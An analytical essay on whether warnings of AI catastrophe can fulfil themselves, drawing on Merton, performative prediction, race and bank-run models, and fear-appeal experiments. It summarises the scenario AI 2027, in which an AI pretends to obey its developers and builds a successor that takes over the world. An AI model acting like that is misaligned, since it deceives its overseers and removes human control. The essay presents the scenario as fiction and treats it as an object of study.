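# Can Warnings of AI Catastrophe Help Bring It About?

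## What a self-fulfilling warning is

For years, researchers, company heads and campaigners have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could end in disaster, which for some of them means human extinction. Some of these warnings include a probability. According to The Irish Times, in September 2026 a researcher from the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill every human being by 2030 above 10 per cent, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI systems might be able to take over the entire internet within a year. Other warnings are catastrophe scenarios, detailed stories that their writers offer as possible ways AI development could go wrong. Both kinds of warning are risk communication, which means telling people about a danger so that they can judge it or act on it.

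Some critics argue that warnings of AI catastrophe make it more likely, because readers who believe them may rush, despair or stop listening. Defenders reply that people cannot avoid a danger they have never imagined, and that a detailed story shows where a decision could still change the outcome. Both are claims about cause and effect, and sociologists had terms for such claims before the field of AI existed.

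### Merton's bank

The American sociologist Robert Merton explained the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an invented bank. One Wednesday in 1932, the president of the thriving Last National Bank notices two dozen factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, though they are not usually paid until Saturday. They have heard a false rumour that the bank is insolvent. No bank holds enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so the rumour comes closer to being true as the queue grows, and the sight of the queue persuades more people to join. By the end of Thursday the bank has failed.

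Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act differently, which "makes the originally false conception come true". By contrast, he noted, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. The original error is hard to detect afterwards because someone who spread a false rumour that a bank was insolvent can cite its failure as proof of having been right. In another of his examples, which is closer to the AI debate, two nations become convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles of arms grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

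The opposite case, now usually called a self-defeating prophecy, is a forecast that changes behaviour in a way that prevents what it foretold. Merton mentioned it only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". The philosopher Carissa Véliz gives an example from boxing in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*. Before their 1971 title fight, Muhammad Ali predicted that Joe Frazier would be no contest. On her account, the boast drove Frazier to fight harder than ever, and Ali lost for the first time.

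Anyone who sincerely warns of a disaster is trying to make a self-defeating prophecy, one that helps prevent what it predicts. If the warning works, it will look mistaken because the disaster never happens. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists famines, oil shortages and other calamities that were predicted but never happened, and he treats fear of AI as the latest in the series. Some of those forecasts were surely just wrong, but we can't tell from the list whether a given warning was mistaken or successful. Lewis himself grants that nuclear war posed a real existential threat and that dismantling warheads reduced it.

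### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the scenario at the centre of the dispute, appeared in April 2025. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues set out what they called their best guess about how AI might surpass human beings within a few years. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material in a livelier style.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI systems to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 has made that research 50 per cent faster. China, with about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, merges its leading laboratories into one collective and then steals Agent-2. The American government draws closer to OpenBrain, each country fears the other's lead, and new models arrive within months of one another. Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, turns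 out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. It pretends to be obedient while preparing to build a successor loyal to itself. The story has two endings from this point. In Race, OpenBrain continues, and the successor takes control of the world and eventually destroys humanity. In Slowdown, the people in charge act on the evidence against Agent-4, the President gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of the trailing American companies, and its researchers gain time to build a safer system.

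*AI 2027* notes in a footnote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling effect, and it denies doing so: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Its stated aim is to "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare". It does not claim that events will follow its story. It calls the pace it depicts for 2027 roughly a median guess and says that things could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he sees value in gaming things out and committing to specific hypotheses, even where a particular one is unlikely.

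The footnote settles less than it seems to. Merton's depositors did not want their bank to fail either.

### How a warning might feed the danger

Critics have proposed four ways that warnings could help bring about a catastrophe. Companies and governments may race, developing AI faster or with less care for fear that a rival will get there first. Citizens and officials may become fatalistic, believing that nothing they do will alter the outcome, and give up on policy. Warnings may use up public trust, so that people ignore a later, better-founded alarm. And AI models may learn from the warnings themselves, because developers train them on text from the internet, including stories of treacherous machines.

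Of these routes, racing works most like the bank run. Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a chapter in a handbook of sociology, explains that a depositor who is unsure about a rumour will still run because he loses little by withdrawing his money if the rumour is false and loses everything by waiting if it is true. A government that hears of a rival's coming superweapon may reason the same way, though racing is far more expensive than withdrawing money. Fatalism resembles another of Merton's cases, the student so convinced he will fail that he worries instead of studying. Lost trust does damage only if a real danger turns up later. The route through training data doesn't require any human to believe the warning. *AI 2027* itself describes how a model that has learned to predict internet text can imitate arbitrary authors. Merton thought the self-fulfilling prophecy was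 unique to human affairs, but he had no reason to consider a machine that learns from human writing.

Véliz, who teaches at the University of Oxford, makes a more general argument in her book *Prophecy* (2026) and in interviews about it. She argues that forecasts about people, unlike forecasts about the weather, change expectations and so make the predicted events more likely, if people believe them. In *Prophecy*, a podcast conversation about the book, Véliz and Green (2026) discuss a job applicant whom a screening algorithm rates as unemployable. Most employers use much the same software or data, so they all turn the applicant down, and the company can then boast that its algorithm is 99.9 per cent accurate. Véliz thinks technology executives do something similar on a larger scale when they describe a future that benefits them and tell everyone else to bring it about.

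When The Irish Times asked her whether forecasts of AI doom do more harm than good, she said yes, adding that risk increases because people pay so much attention to the forecasts and panic over them. Frightened people can freeze, or can hand power to those who do not deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. This was her judgement, and she cited no measurement. Her theory also allows for the opposite effect. According to the summary of another interview, unSILOed's *Episode 657* (2026), she regards forecasts as acts that often become either self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

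She advises the public to treat predictions as invitations to defy them, and *AI 2027* would presumably welcome that response to its own. The case for the scenario rests on leverage points, places in a system where a small intervention changes the outcome a great deal. The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge at a single decision, so a reader who gets that far has seen at least one place to intervene. Critics answer that the story makes the frightening outcome look unavoidable and hides the other places where someone could act, so the two sides disagree partly about how people read it.

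Merton had little faith in talking people out of a false belief. He thought American bank runs subsided because deposit insurance and other banking laws removed the grounds for panic. Bank suspensions fell from an average of 2,276 a year around the 1929 crash to 28 a year in the twelve years after federal deposit insurance began. If warnings about AI do feed a race, the matching remedy would be rules that make it safe to go slowly, which silence about the danger would not create.

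### Three claims that people run together

A warning can change behaviour without raising the risk of catastrophe, and it can raise the risk without making itself true. Let *p*₀ be the chance of catastrophe if nobody had issued the warning, and *p*₁ the chance given that somebody did. If a reader of *AI 2027* switches careers without affecting the risk, the warning has changed behaviour but *p*₀ and *p*₁ are equal. A warning raises the risk if *p*₁ is greater than *p*₀. It makes itself true, as in Merton's example of a bank run, only if *p*₀ was close to zero and the catastrophe then happens because of the warning.

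Suppose, for illustration, that *p*₀ is 10 per cent and *p*₁ is 12 per cent. The warning has then added two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. But if the catastrophe came, there would still be a five in six chance that it would have happened without the warning, assuming that the warning never also prevents a disaster that would otherwise have occurred. A warning can therefore do serious harm without being self-fulfilling.

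Véliz's answer to the newspaper is a claim about raised risk. She did not say that panic brings about the extinction that the forecasters describe, and she seems to worry most about a different harm. In Dave Troy Presents' *The Power of Predictions with Carissa Véliz*, she argues that loud warnings about killer robots distract from AI's real danger, its use as a technology of authoritarian rule. A public that panics and signs its rights over to an AI company has suffered a real loss, but the extinction forecast is no closer to coming true unless that company goes on to build something lethal.

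### Whether the belief has to be false

Merton's definition fits AI badly in one respect. His depositors were mistaken when they joined the queue, whereas people who warn about AI think the danger already exists, whether or not anyone mentions it. If they are right, a warning that makes matters worse is more like a shout of "fire" in a burning theatre, which may cause a crush at the doors but does not start the fire.

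Others deny that the danger exists. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) checks the standard chain of reasoning, from runaway self-improvement to lethal misalignment, against the record of 2023 to 2025 and finds none of the required phenomena. That record is already out of date, and it could never have revealed much about systems that nobody had yet built. This view is also hard to combine with the self-fulfilling charge, because if AI cannot destroy humanity, no number of warnings will make it do so. The charge only makes sense for someone who thinks catastrophe is both possible and avoidable. Outright sceptics therefore tend to make other complaints. *Humanity in the Age of AI* calls the thesis an ideological distraction, and Lewis fears bad regulation.

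Biggs replaces the word "false" with "arbitrary". Suppose that police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back. It is more useful to ask whether the crowd would have dispersed had the police held off than whether it was "really" peaceable beforehand. If it would have dispersed, the belief that it was violent was arbitrary, in the sense that a different belief would have created a different reality. This approach suits AI well, since nobody can say how dangerous an unbuilt system "really" is without considering how people will build it.

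He adds a condition of his own: at least some of those involved must wrongly think their belief merely reflects the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so he does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that openly says it is racing only because others are would not count either. In the AI debate, the term usually means any belief or forecast that causes the behaviour that makes it come true. This looser sense is more useful for AI, because a race is no safer when the racers understand what is driving it.

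Even the famous bank story is less clear-cut than it seems. Biggs reviews statistical studies of American bank failures, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932. Runs could force sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks. The banks that failed already had different fundamentals from those that survived. An onlooker would have seen a queue and then a collapse whether the run destroyed a sound bank or the bank was already failing.

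### The test

We can tell the cases apart by asking whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. Researchers can come close to running this test in schools. They tell teachers at the start of the year that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, have unusual potential, and later compare those pupils with the rest. Biggs reports that under the most favourable conditions, the chosen pupils score about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests, which puts 63 per cent of them above the other group's median. Such experiments show that a belief can fulfil itself to a modest degree, but not how often arbitrary beliefs do so in ordinary life, and teachers' expectations are mostly accurate.

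Nobody can run the comparison on AI catastrophe as a whole. There is only one history, the catastrophe has not happened, and the starting risk is in dispute. The Irish Times cites nine forecasters who put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent, and a study of 89 superforecasters and other experts that put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38 per cent. Evidence has to come from the steps between a warning and a catastrophe: whether the warning reached decision-makers, whether they believed it, whether it changed what they did, and whether that made the technology more dangerous.

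The third link is the easiest to fake. Biggs raises the problem with Merton's main application, the white Americans who denied black children good schools on the ground that they were less able. He suspects that this belief was largely an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have led to better schools. A company that says it must hurry because a rival is hurrying may likewise be using the rival to justify what it already meant to do for money. An executive who reads *AI 2027* in April and orders more chips in May may have planned the order in March. Defenders of warnings face the same problem, since a safety law that follows a famous scenario counts in the scenario's favour only if legislators would not have passed the law anyway.

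## Models of how a public forecast changes its outcome

Economists were debating forecasts that change their own outcomes twenty years before Merton's bank example. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, claimed that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause people to act in ways that changed the outcome.

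A formal account of how a public forecast can change its outcome appeared in 1954, and later models applied similar reasoning to bank runs and arms races. These models can be used to work out what would have to be true for a warning about AI to do harm, and how much harm it would do. They cannot prove that such warnings do harm, because nobody has measured the quantities in the equations.

### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

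Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked whether a public prediction could alter events and still come true. In the same year, Herbert Simon asked this about elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. A published poll may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the one who is behind, so a pollster who publishes his private forecast without adjusting it for this effect may make it wrong.

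Let *f* be the published forecast and *x*(*f*) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct only if *f* = *x*(*f*), which makes *f* a fixed point of *x*. Suppose both numbers are probabilities, between 0 and 1. The outcome cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. So if the outcome never jumps as the forecast moves from 0 to 1, it must equal the forecast for at least one value of *f*.

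Morgenstern was therefore wrong to think that publication always spoils a forecast, but the proof gives forecasters little practical help. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding the correct figure requires knowing the public's whole response, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that the correct figure depends on the degree of belief. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

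Nor does a fixed point have to be a happy one. If a forecast of certain extinction caused extinction, it would be perfectly correct.

### A straight-line response

The easiest response to work through is a straight line, *x* = *a* + *bf*, where *x* is the chance of catastrophe and *f* is the chance people assign to it after hearing the forecast. The constant *a* is the risk if everyone believed it was zero, and *b* measures how strongly the risk responds to belief. Alarm raises the risk if *b* is positive, for instance by encouraging racing, and lowers it if *b* is negative, because people take precautions that work. The figures in this table are invented.

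| | *a* | *b* | Risk if people believe 0.10 | Risk if people believe 0.60 | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm feeds the danger | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Alarm prompts precautions | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

When alarm increases the danger, a scenario that moves readers' estimate of the risk from 0.10 to 0.60 raises the actual risk from 0.15 to 0.40. That would be a terrible effect, but the actual risk is still well below the readers' new estimate. People who think forecasters overstate the danger and people who think forecasters add to it may therefore both be right.

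When alarm prompts precautions, the same change in belief cuts the risk from 0.45 to 0.20. The forecast now looks three times too high, and nobody can observe the 0.45 risk that would have existed without the precautions. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast of a disease's spread that leads to drastic public health measures and later appears inaccurate, largely because people acted on it.

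The accurate forecast also differs from the most useful one. Where alarm prompts precautions, a forecaster who allows for the public's reaction can accurately publish a risk of one third. Publishing 0.60 instead would be inaccurate but would make the actual risk lower. Where alarm increases the danger, she would do least harm by announcing that there is no risk. The actual risk would then be 0.10, half what it would be if she published the accurate forecast. But if forecasters choose numbers for their effect, readers may stop believing them, and their forecasts will then have no effect.

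The straight line assumes that each extra point of belief does the same amount of harm or good, whoever holds it. This can't be right for AI, where a few hundred executives and officials probably matter more than millions of other readers. The same story might also push a company to hurry and a legislature to regulate. *b* would then be the sum of opposing effects, so a small *b* could mean either that nobody reacted or that two large reactions cancelled out.

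To measure *b*, researchers would have to break it into parts. *Performative Power in Science* draws on Morgenstern to argue that a forecast's influence depends on how relevant it is to people, how many it reaches, and how far they believe it and act on it. For a catastrophe scenario, that means quantifying each step between the warning and the catastrophe. A survey can show how many decision-makers read the scenario and how far they believed it, but working out how much their actions changed the risk is much harder.

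### Revising the forecast

Forecasters can revise their figures after seeing the outcome, and machine learning researchers have studied this process since 2020 under the name performative prediction. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank judges that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

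Perdomo and colleagues call a predictive model stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from using it. For a single probability, this is the same as the 1954 condition. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that a stable prediction is a fixed point whenever the scoring rule gives its best score only to the true probability. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. The stable value is *μ*/(1 − *ε*), where *μ* is the part of the bias that does not depend on the forecast and *ε* is the strength of the feedback. This has the same form as the straight line's fixed point, *a*/(1 − *b*).

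Suppose that a forecaster in the first row of the table starts at 0.10, learns that the risk has become 0.15, publishes that figure, and keeps revising in this way. Her next figures are 0.175 and 0.1875, and they approach 0.20. In the second row, her figures swing from 0.45 to 0.275 to 0.3625 before settling at one third. Both sequences settle because *b* is between -1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated revision settles if outcomes are not too sensitive to the model, and can fail to settle if they are.

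Thresholds cause worse problems. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is one half or more, and 1 whenever it is less. A forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast to match the last outcome will alternate between 1 and 0 for ever. Politics may sometimes work like this. If a government ignored a danger until the official estimate reached 50 per cent and then removed it completely, its advisers could not publish an accurate estimate. Any estimate of 50 per cent or more would look like a false alarm, and any lower estimate would prove disastrously low.

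Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets around this problem by choosing at random between forecasts on either side of the jump. He proves that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, however irregular the response. He also shows that they can be of little use. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who picks at random between 50 per cent and a figure just above it is right on average, but people learn nothing from her forecast. If she had forecast zero, the event would have happened only 1 per cent of the time, and her forecast would have been nearly perfect.

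The algorithm also needs repeated rounds to learn from, and its error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. A school that makes predictions about its pupils gets a new group to learn from every year, but human extinction provides no such rounds.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of predicting well. Learning fits the forecast to the world as it stands, while steering pushes the world into a state that suits the forecast better. Véliz's complaint is roughly that technology executives steer and call it learning. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* describes procedures that remove the incentive to steer by having the forecaster repeatedly treat the outcome as given and choose the best prediction for it. The resulting predictions are honest, but where there are several fixed points, the one they reach depends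 on arbitrary factors such as the starting point.

### A bank with two futures

Bank runs are the standard example of a situation with several fixed points. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled them in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), where a bank lets depositors withdraw their money at any time but invests it in projects that pay well only if the bank doesn't take the money out early.

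Suppose 100 depositors each put 1 into a bank, which invests the money in projects. The projects return 2 for every 1 invested if they run to the end, but only the original 1 if the bank stops them early. A quarter of the depositors will need cash early, but none of them knows in advance who it will be, so the bank promises 1.25 to anyone who withdraws before the end. If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out 31.25 and leaves 68.75 invested. That grows to 137.50, or about 1.83 for each of the other 75, which is more than they would have received by withdrawing early. If all 100 withdraw early, the bank can pay only 80 of them and the last 20 get nothing. A depositor who expects a run therefore does better to try to withdraw early than to wait.

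The dividing line is 60 early withdrawals, at which point those who wait get exactly 1.25. There are two stable outcomes, 25 withdrawals and 100, and a forecast of either would be correct. The effect of a mistaken forecast depends on whether it is above or below 60. If a newspaper predicts 40 withdrawals and everyone believes it, the patient depositors still do better by waiting, so only 25 people withdraw and the forecast proves too high. If it predicts 70, all 100 withdraw. Unlike in the straight-line examples, a frightening forecast can produce something worse than it predicted. Diamond and Dybvig thought that almost anything, including a gloomy government forecast or even sunspots, could set off a run if depositors took it as a signal.

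In their model the bank is sound until the run begins, though Biggs's review of real bank failures gives some reason to doubt that real banks are. The bank also pays depositors in the order they arrive, and depositors cannot agree among themselves to wait. For the model to apply to AI, development would have to follow a path that stays safe as long as everybody expects it to. Researchers would then have to find the tipping point and work out how close current expectations are to it. A warning that has no effect when expectations are far from that point could be ruinous when they are near it, so the fact that past warnings were harmless is weak evidence that the next one will be.

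Whether a forecast fulfils itself also depends on who hears it. Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and a group of almost entirely trackers tends to fulfil its own expectations. Drivers are hermits when they avoid a road because they expect everyone else to take it, and their expectations tend to defeat themselves. An AI company that races because its competitors are racing is a tracker. A government that steps in because it expects the companies to be reckless behaves more like a hermit. A published forecast of a reckless race reaches both, and its net effect depends on which has more control over what happens next.

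### Two developers who would both rather restrain

Palacio-Vera compares trackers to the players in an assurance game, where each side would cooperate if it were sure the other would. In an AI version of the game, two developers, either companies or countries, each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, and each receives one of these payoffs.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
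| You restrain | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

Both developers like mutual restraint best. Let *p* now stand for the chance that the rival shows restraint. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is greater than two thirds, so a developer who sincerely wants nobody to race will still race if it is only 60 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint.

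A catastrophe scenario can change this calculation in two ways. It may persuade developers that racing is more dangerous than they thought, which lowers both racing payoffs by some amount *d*. Restraint is then the better choice if *p* is greater than (2 − *d*)/3. If *d* is 0.8, for example, the threshold falls to 0.4, and if *d* is more than 2, restraint is better whatever the rival does. But the scenario may also portray a rival who will never hold back. An American official who finds the Chinese theft in *AI 2027* convincing, for instance, will probably lower his estimate of *p*.

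Suppose that a developer starts with *p* at 0.7 and restrains. A new scenario then lowers *p* to 0.5. If the scenario also raises *d* to 0.3, the threshold falls only to about 0.57, which is still above *p*, so the developer begins to race. If it raises *d* to 0.8, restraint is still the better choice. The advantage of restraint over racing is 3*p* − 2 + *d*, so a scenario that lowers confidence in the rival by 0.1 must raise *d* by 0.3 to compensate.

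This calculation favors warnings because it counts the danger only against the side that races. A lethal AI system would also kill the people who had shown restraint. Suppose both sides lose *k* if either of them races. Restraint is then the better choice if *p* is greater than 2/(3 + *k*). When *k* is 1, the threshold is one half, compared with one third when *d* is 1 in the earlier calculation. The threshold never reaches zero, however large *k* becomes, because a developer who is certain that the rival will race expects the catastrophe either way and so races too. (If two racers are more dangerous than one, restraint regains some of its value.) So the horror of a scenario's ending may matter less than whether readers think their own restraint would help to avoid it.

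Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction. This complacency may lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI, but it may also make them less likely to attack a rival's AI programme out of fear. A scenario vivid enough to end the complacency would presumably make governments take the danger more seriously, but also make such an attack more likely.

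A published scenario could also help in the assurance game by raising *p*, because both sides can read it, unlike a secret briefing to one government. If each developer knows that the other has read the scenario and been frightened by the technology, each has a reason to expect more restraint from the other.

These conclusions depend on the payoffs being roughly right. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the players would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would race however much they trusted each other. Distrust could then do no further damage, and a warning could help if it raised *d* by more than 1. The charge that scenarios cause racing by spreading suspicion therefore holds only if developers who trusted each other would hold back. To test whether they would, researchers would need to know how executives and officials privately rank the four outcomes, and what they believe about their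 rivals before and after reading a scenario. Public statements are not enough, because executives have obvious reasons to say they would stop if their rivals did.

### Knowing how close the rival is

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the race to build AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its team's chosen safety level; otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much each team minds if a rival wins safely. With full enmity, losing to a rival is as bad for a team as the disaster.

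Adding teams or enmity can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also increases when the teams know more about one another's capabilities and their own.

The case of two teams with full enmity, whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, shows why. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each does best by choosing a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both know everything, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because with any more the other team could overtake it by taking no precautions. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to about 67 per cent. Ignorance lowers the risk because a team that might be far ahead or far behind has less reason to give up safety for a little extra speed.

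In this model, a scenario would be most dangerous if it led the leader to believe that the other team was only just behind. The leader would cut the same corners even if that belief were false. *AI 2027* describes such a race, but in its Slowdown ending a transfer of computing power gives the leader more room for safety, which is close to what the model supports.

Secrecy can also add danger. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and they worry that two governments could go to war because each thought it was ahead. Secrecy about capabilities might therefore raise the risk of war even if it lowers the risk of accidents. Secrecy about conduct can encourage racing, because in the assurance game a developer has every reason to hold back if it can see that its rival is doing so. Inspectors who could confirm this would make racing less attractive.

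*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the first team to finish takes everything, that safety precautions always slow a team down, and that each team chooses its safety level once. Because of the last assumption, a team in the model cannot see trouble coming and slow down. Applying the model requires measuring how much a given precaution slows a team, how large the lead is, how large the leader thinks it is, and how bad each team thinks losing would be. Outsiders can estimate the lead from published AI models, but they would need access to the companies to measure most of the rest.

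### Spirals and deterrence

None of these models explains why a rival's behaviour looks threatening. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, addressed this in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), where he compared two accounts of how states respond to threats. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but like Merton's two nations they arm against each other out of fear and end up less secure. In the deterrence model, one side really is an aggressor that sees concessions as weakness, and war results when its opponents fail to show that they will resist.

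The two models imply opposite policies. Threats and a military build-up make a spiral worse but may restrain an aggressor, and gestures of goodwill may end a spiral but encourage an aggressor. A government therefore needs to know what kind of opponent it has. Jervis thought governments often misjudge this because they assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious, so they see no innocent explanation when the other side reacts with alarm.

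A warning that a rival is about to build an all-powerful AI can also either help cause the danger or help avert it. If the rival is acting out of fear, a warning that leads to a crash programme may create the opponent it described. If the rival is determined to dominate, the warning may give others time to respond. Rendall and colleagues lean towards the first reading. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and advise the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. If they have misjudged China, American restraint could let it take the lead.

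Jervis wrote about fear of other states, but AI catastrophe scenarios usually add fear of the technology itself. Rendall and colleagues treat the dangers of being overtaken and of war as familiar from earlier arms races, and the loss of human control as new. A spiral depends on the belief that the other side would gain from winning. A government that expected even the winner to lose control of its AI would have less reason to fear being conquered by a victorious rival, though it would still have reason to fear the rival's carelessness. Two scenarios with equally terrible endings could therefore have opposite effects on a race if one made readers fear China and the other made them fear Agent-4.

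## Experiments on frightening messages about health, crime and climate

The models do not establish what frightened people do. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1950s, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students illustrated lectures on tooth decay. The most alarming version changed the students' habits least. Many later experiments, on dangers from tetanus to smoking, found the opposite. Such messages, which researchers call fear appeals, describe a threat to get people to adopt a remedy, such as a vaccine, and they work if people adopt it.

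### Threat first, then efficacy

Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both results in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Her *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) explains the model step by step and applies it to environmental and technological dangers as well as to health.

People who receive a warning first judge how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, they do nothing. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials urged 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they underestimated the danger or assumed their house had less radon than most.

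If the threat seems serious, people then consider whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will take some to the beach, which Witte calls danger control. Someone who fears skin cancer but thinks nothing can prevent it may instead try to manage the fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk, or deciding that the campaigners are manipulating him (reactance). Witte calls these reactions fear control and argues that they get in the way of danger control, as when a person who is denying the threat of AIDS does not ask a partner to use condoms.

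In this model, the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy, their confidence in the remedy, determines which kind of response they choose. The response changes at what Witte calls the critical point, where the threat starts to outweigh that confidence. People with high confidence never reach this point, so a scarier message always persuades them more. People with very low confidence reach it at once. For everyone in between, each increase in the threat makes the message more persuasive until they suddenly give up. A scenario that begins with job losses and ends with extinction might therefore persuade readers at first but make them give up by the end.

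Witte thought that official warnings often describe a threat without explaining how to deal with it. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11 per cent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

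The model is hard to refute because researchers have no common scale for threat and efficacy. When a message fails, they can always say the audience had passed the critical point. A fair test has to vary threat and efficacy separately, and few experiments have done so.

### The average effect of fear

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended. That would put about 61 per cent of the people who saw it above the average of the comparison group.

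Messages that included an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, while those without one had half the effect, 0.21, though it was still positive. Messages also worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than when they recommended a lasting habit (0.21). Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted the samples by message, recommended behaviour and audience, and found no category in which fear appeals backfired.

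That finding is about averages, and results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. Some were strongly negative. In one 1966 experiment with 52 smokers, the more frightening message had an effect of −1.57 on behaviour. The average was also negative for one category, messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as a suntan or a daring style of driving (−0.11, from 18 samples), though this was too small to distinguish from zero.

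The same data offer a partial test of Witte's critical point. In 21 samples, researchers had used at least three levels of fear, and the most frightening message did no better or worse than the moderate one (−0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way). More fear therefore seems to add nothing beyond a certain level, but there is no sign of the sharp drop in effectiveness that Janis and Feshbach's result suggested. One of these experiments, from 1966, also had three levels of efficacy. Going from moderate to high fear helped most among the people with the least confidence in the remedy. Witte would expect those people to give up as the threat grew, though a single experiment can't settle the matter.

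Messages that stressed only how severe the outcome would be improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Messages that also stressed the reader's own risk did change behaviour. This matters for AI scenarios because hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be severe, but people disagree about how likely it is.

### Why two reviews disagree

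Two years earlier, *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) had reached a much less encouraging conclusion. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour. Just six qualified, and in those, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) reports that the overall effect of fear on behaviour in the earlier review was 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

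The two reviews disagree partly because they counted different things as success. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one figure for each sample, and about four-fifths of their samples measured the result on the day people saw the message. It is much easier to intend to quit smoking that day than to have quit a year later. Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, which is the right standard for judging whether warnings prevent harm, but it left them with very little evidence.

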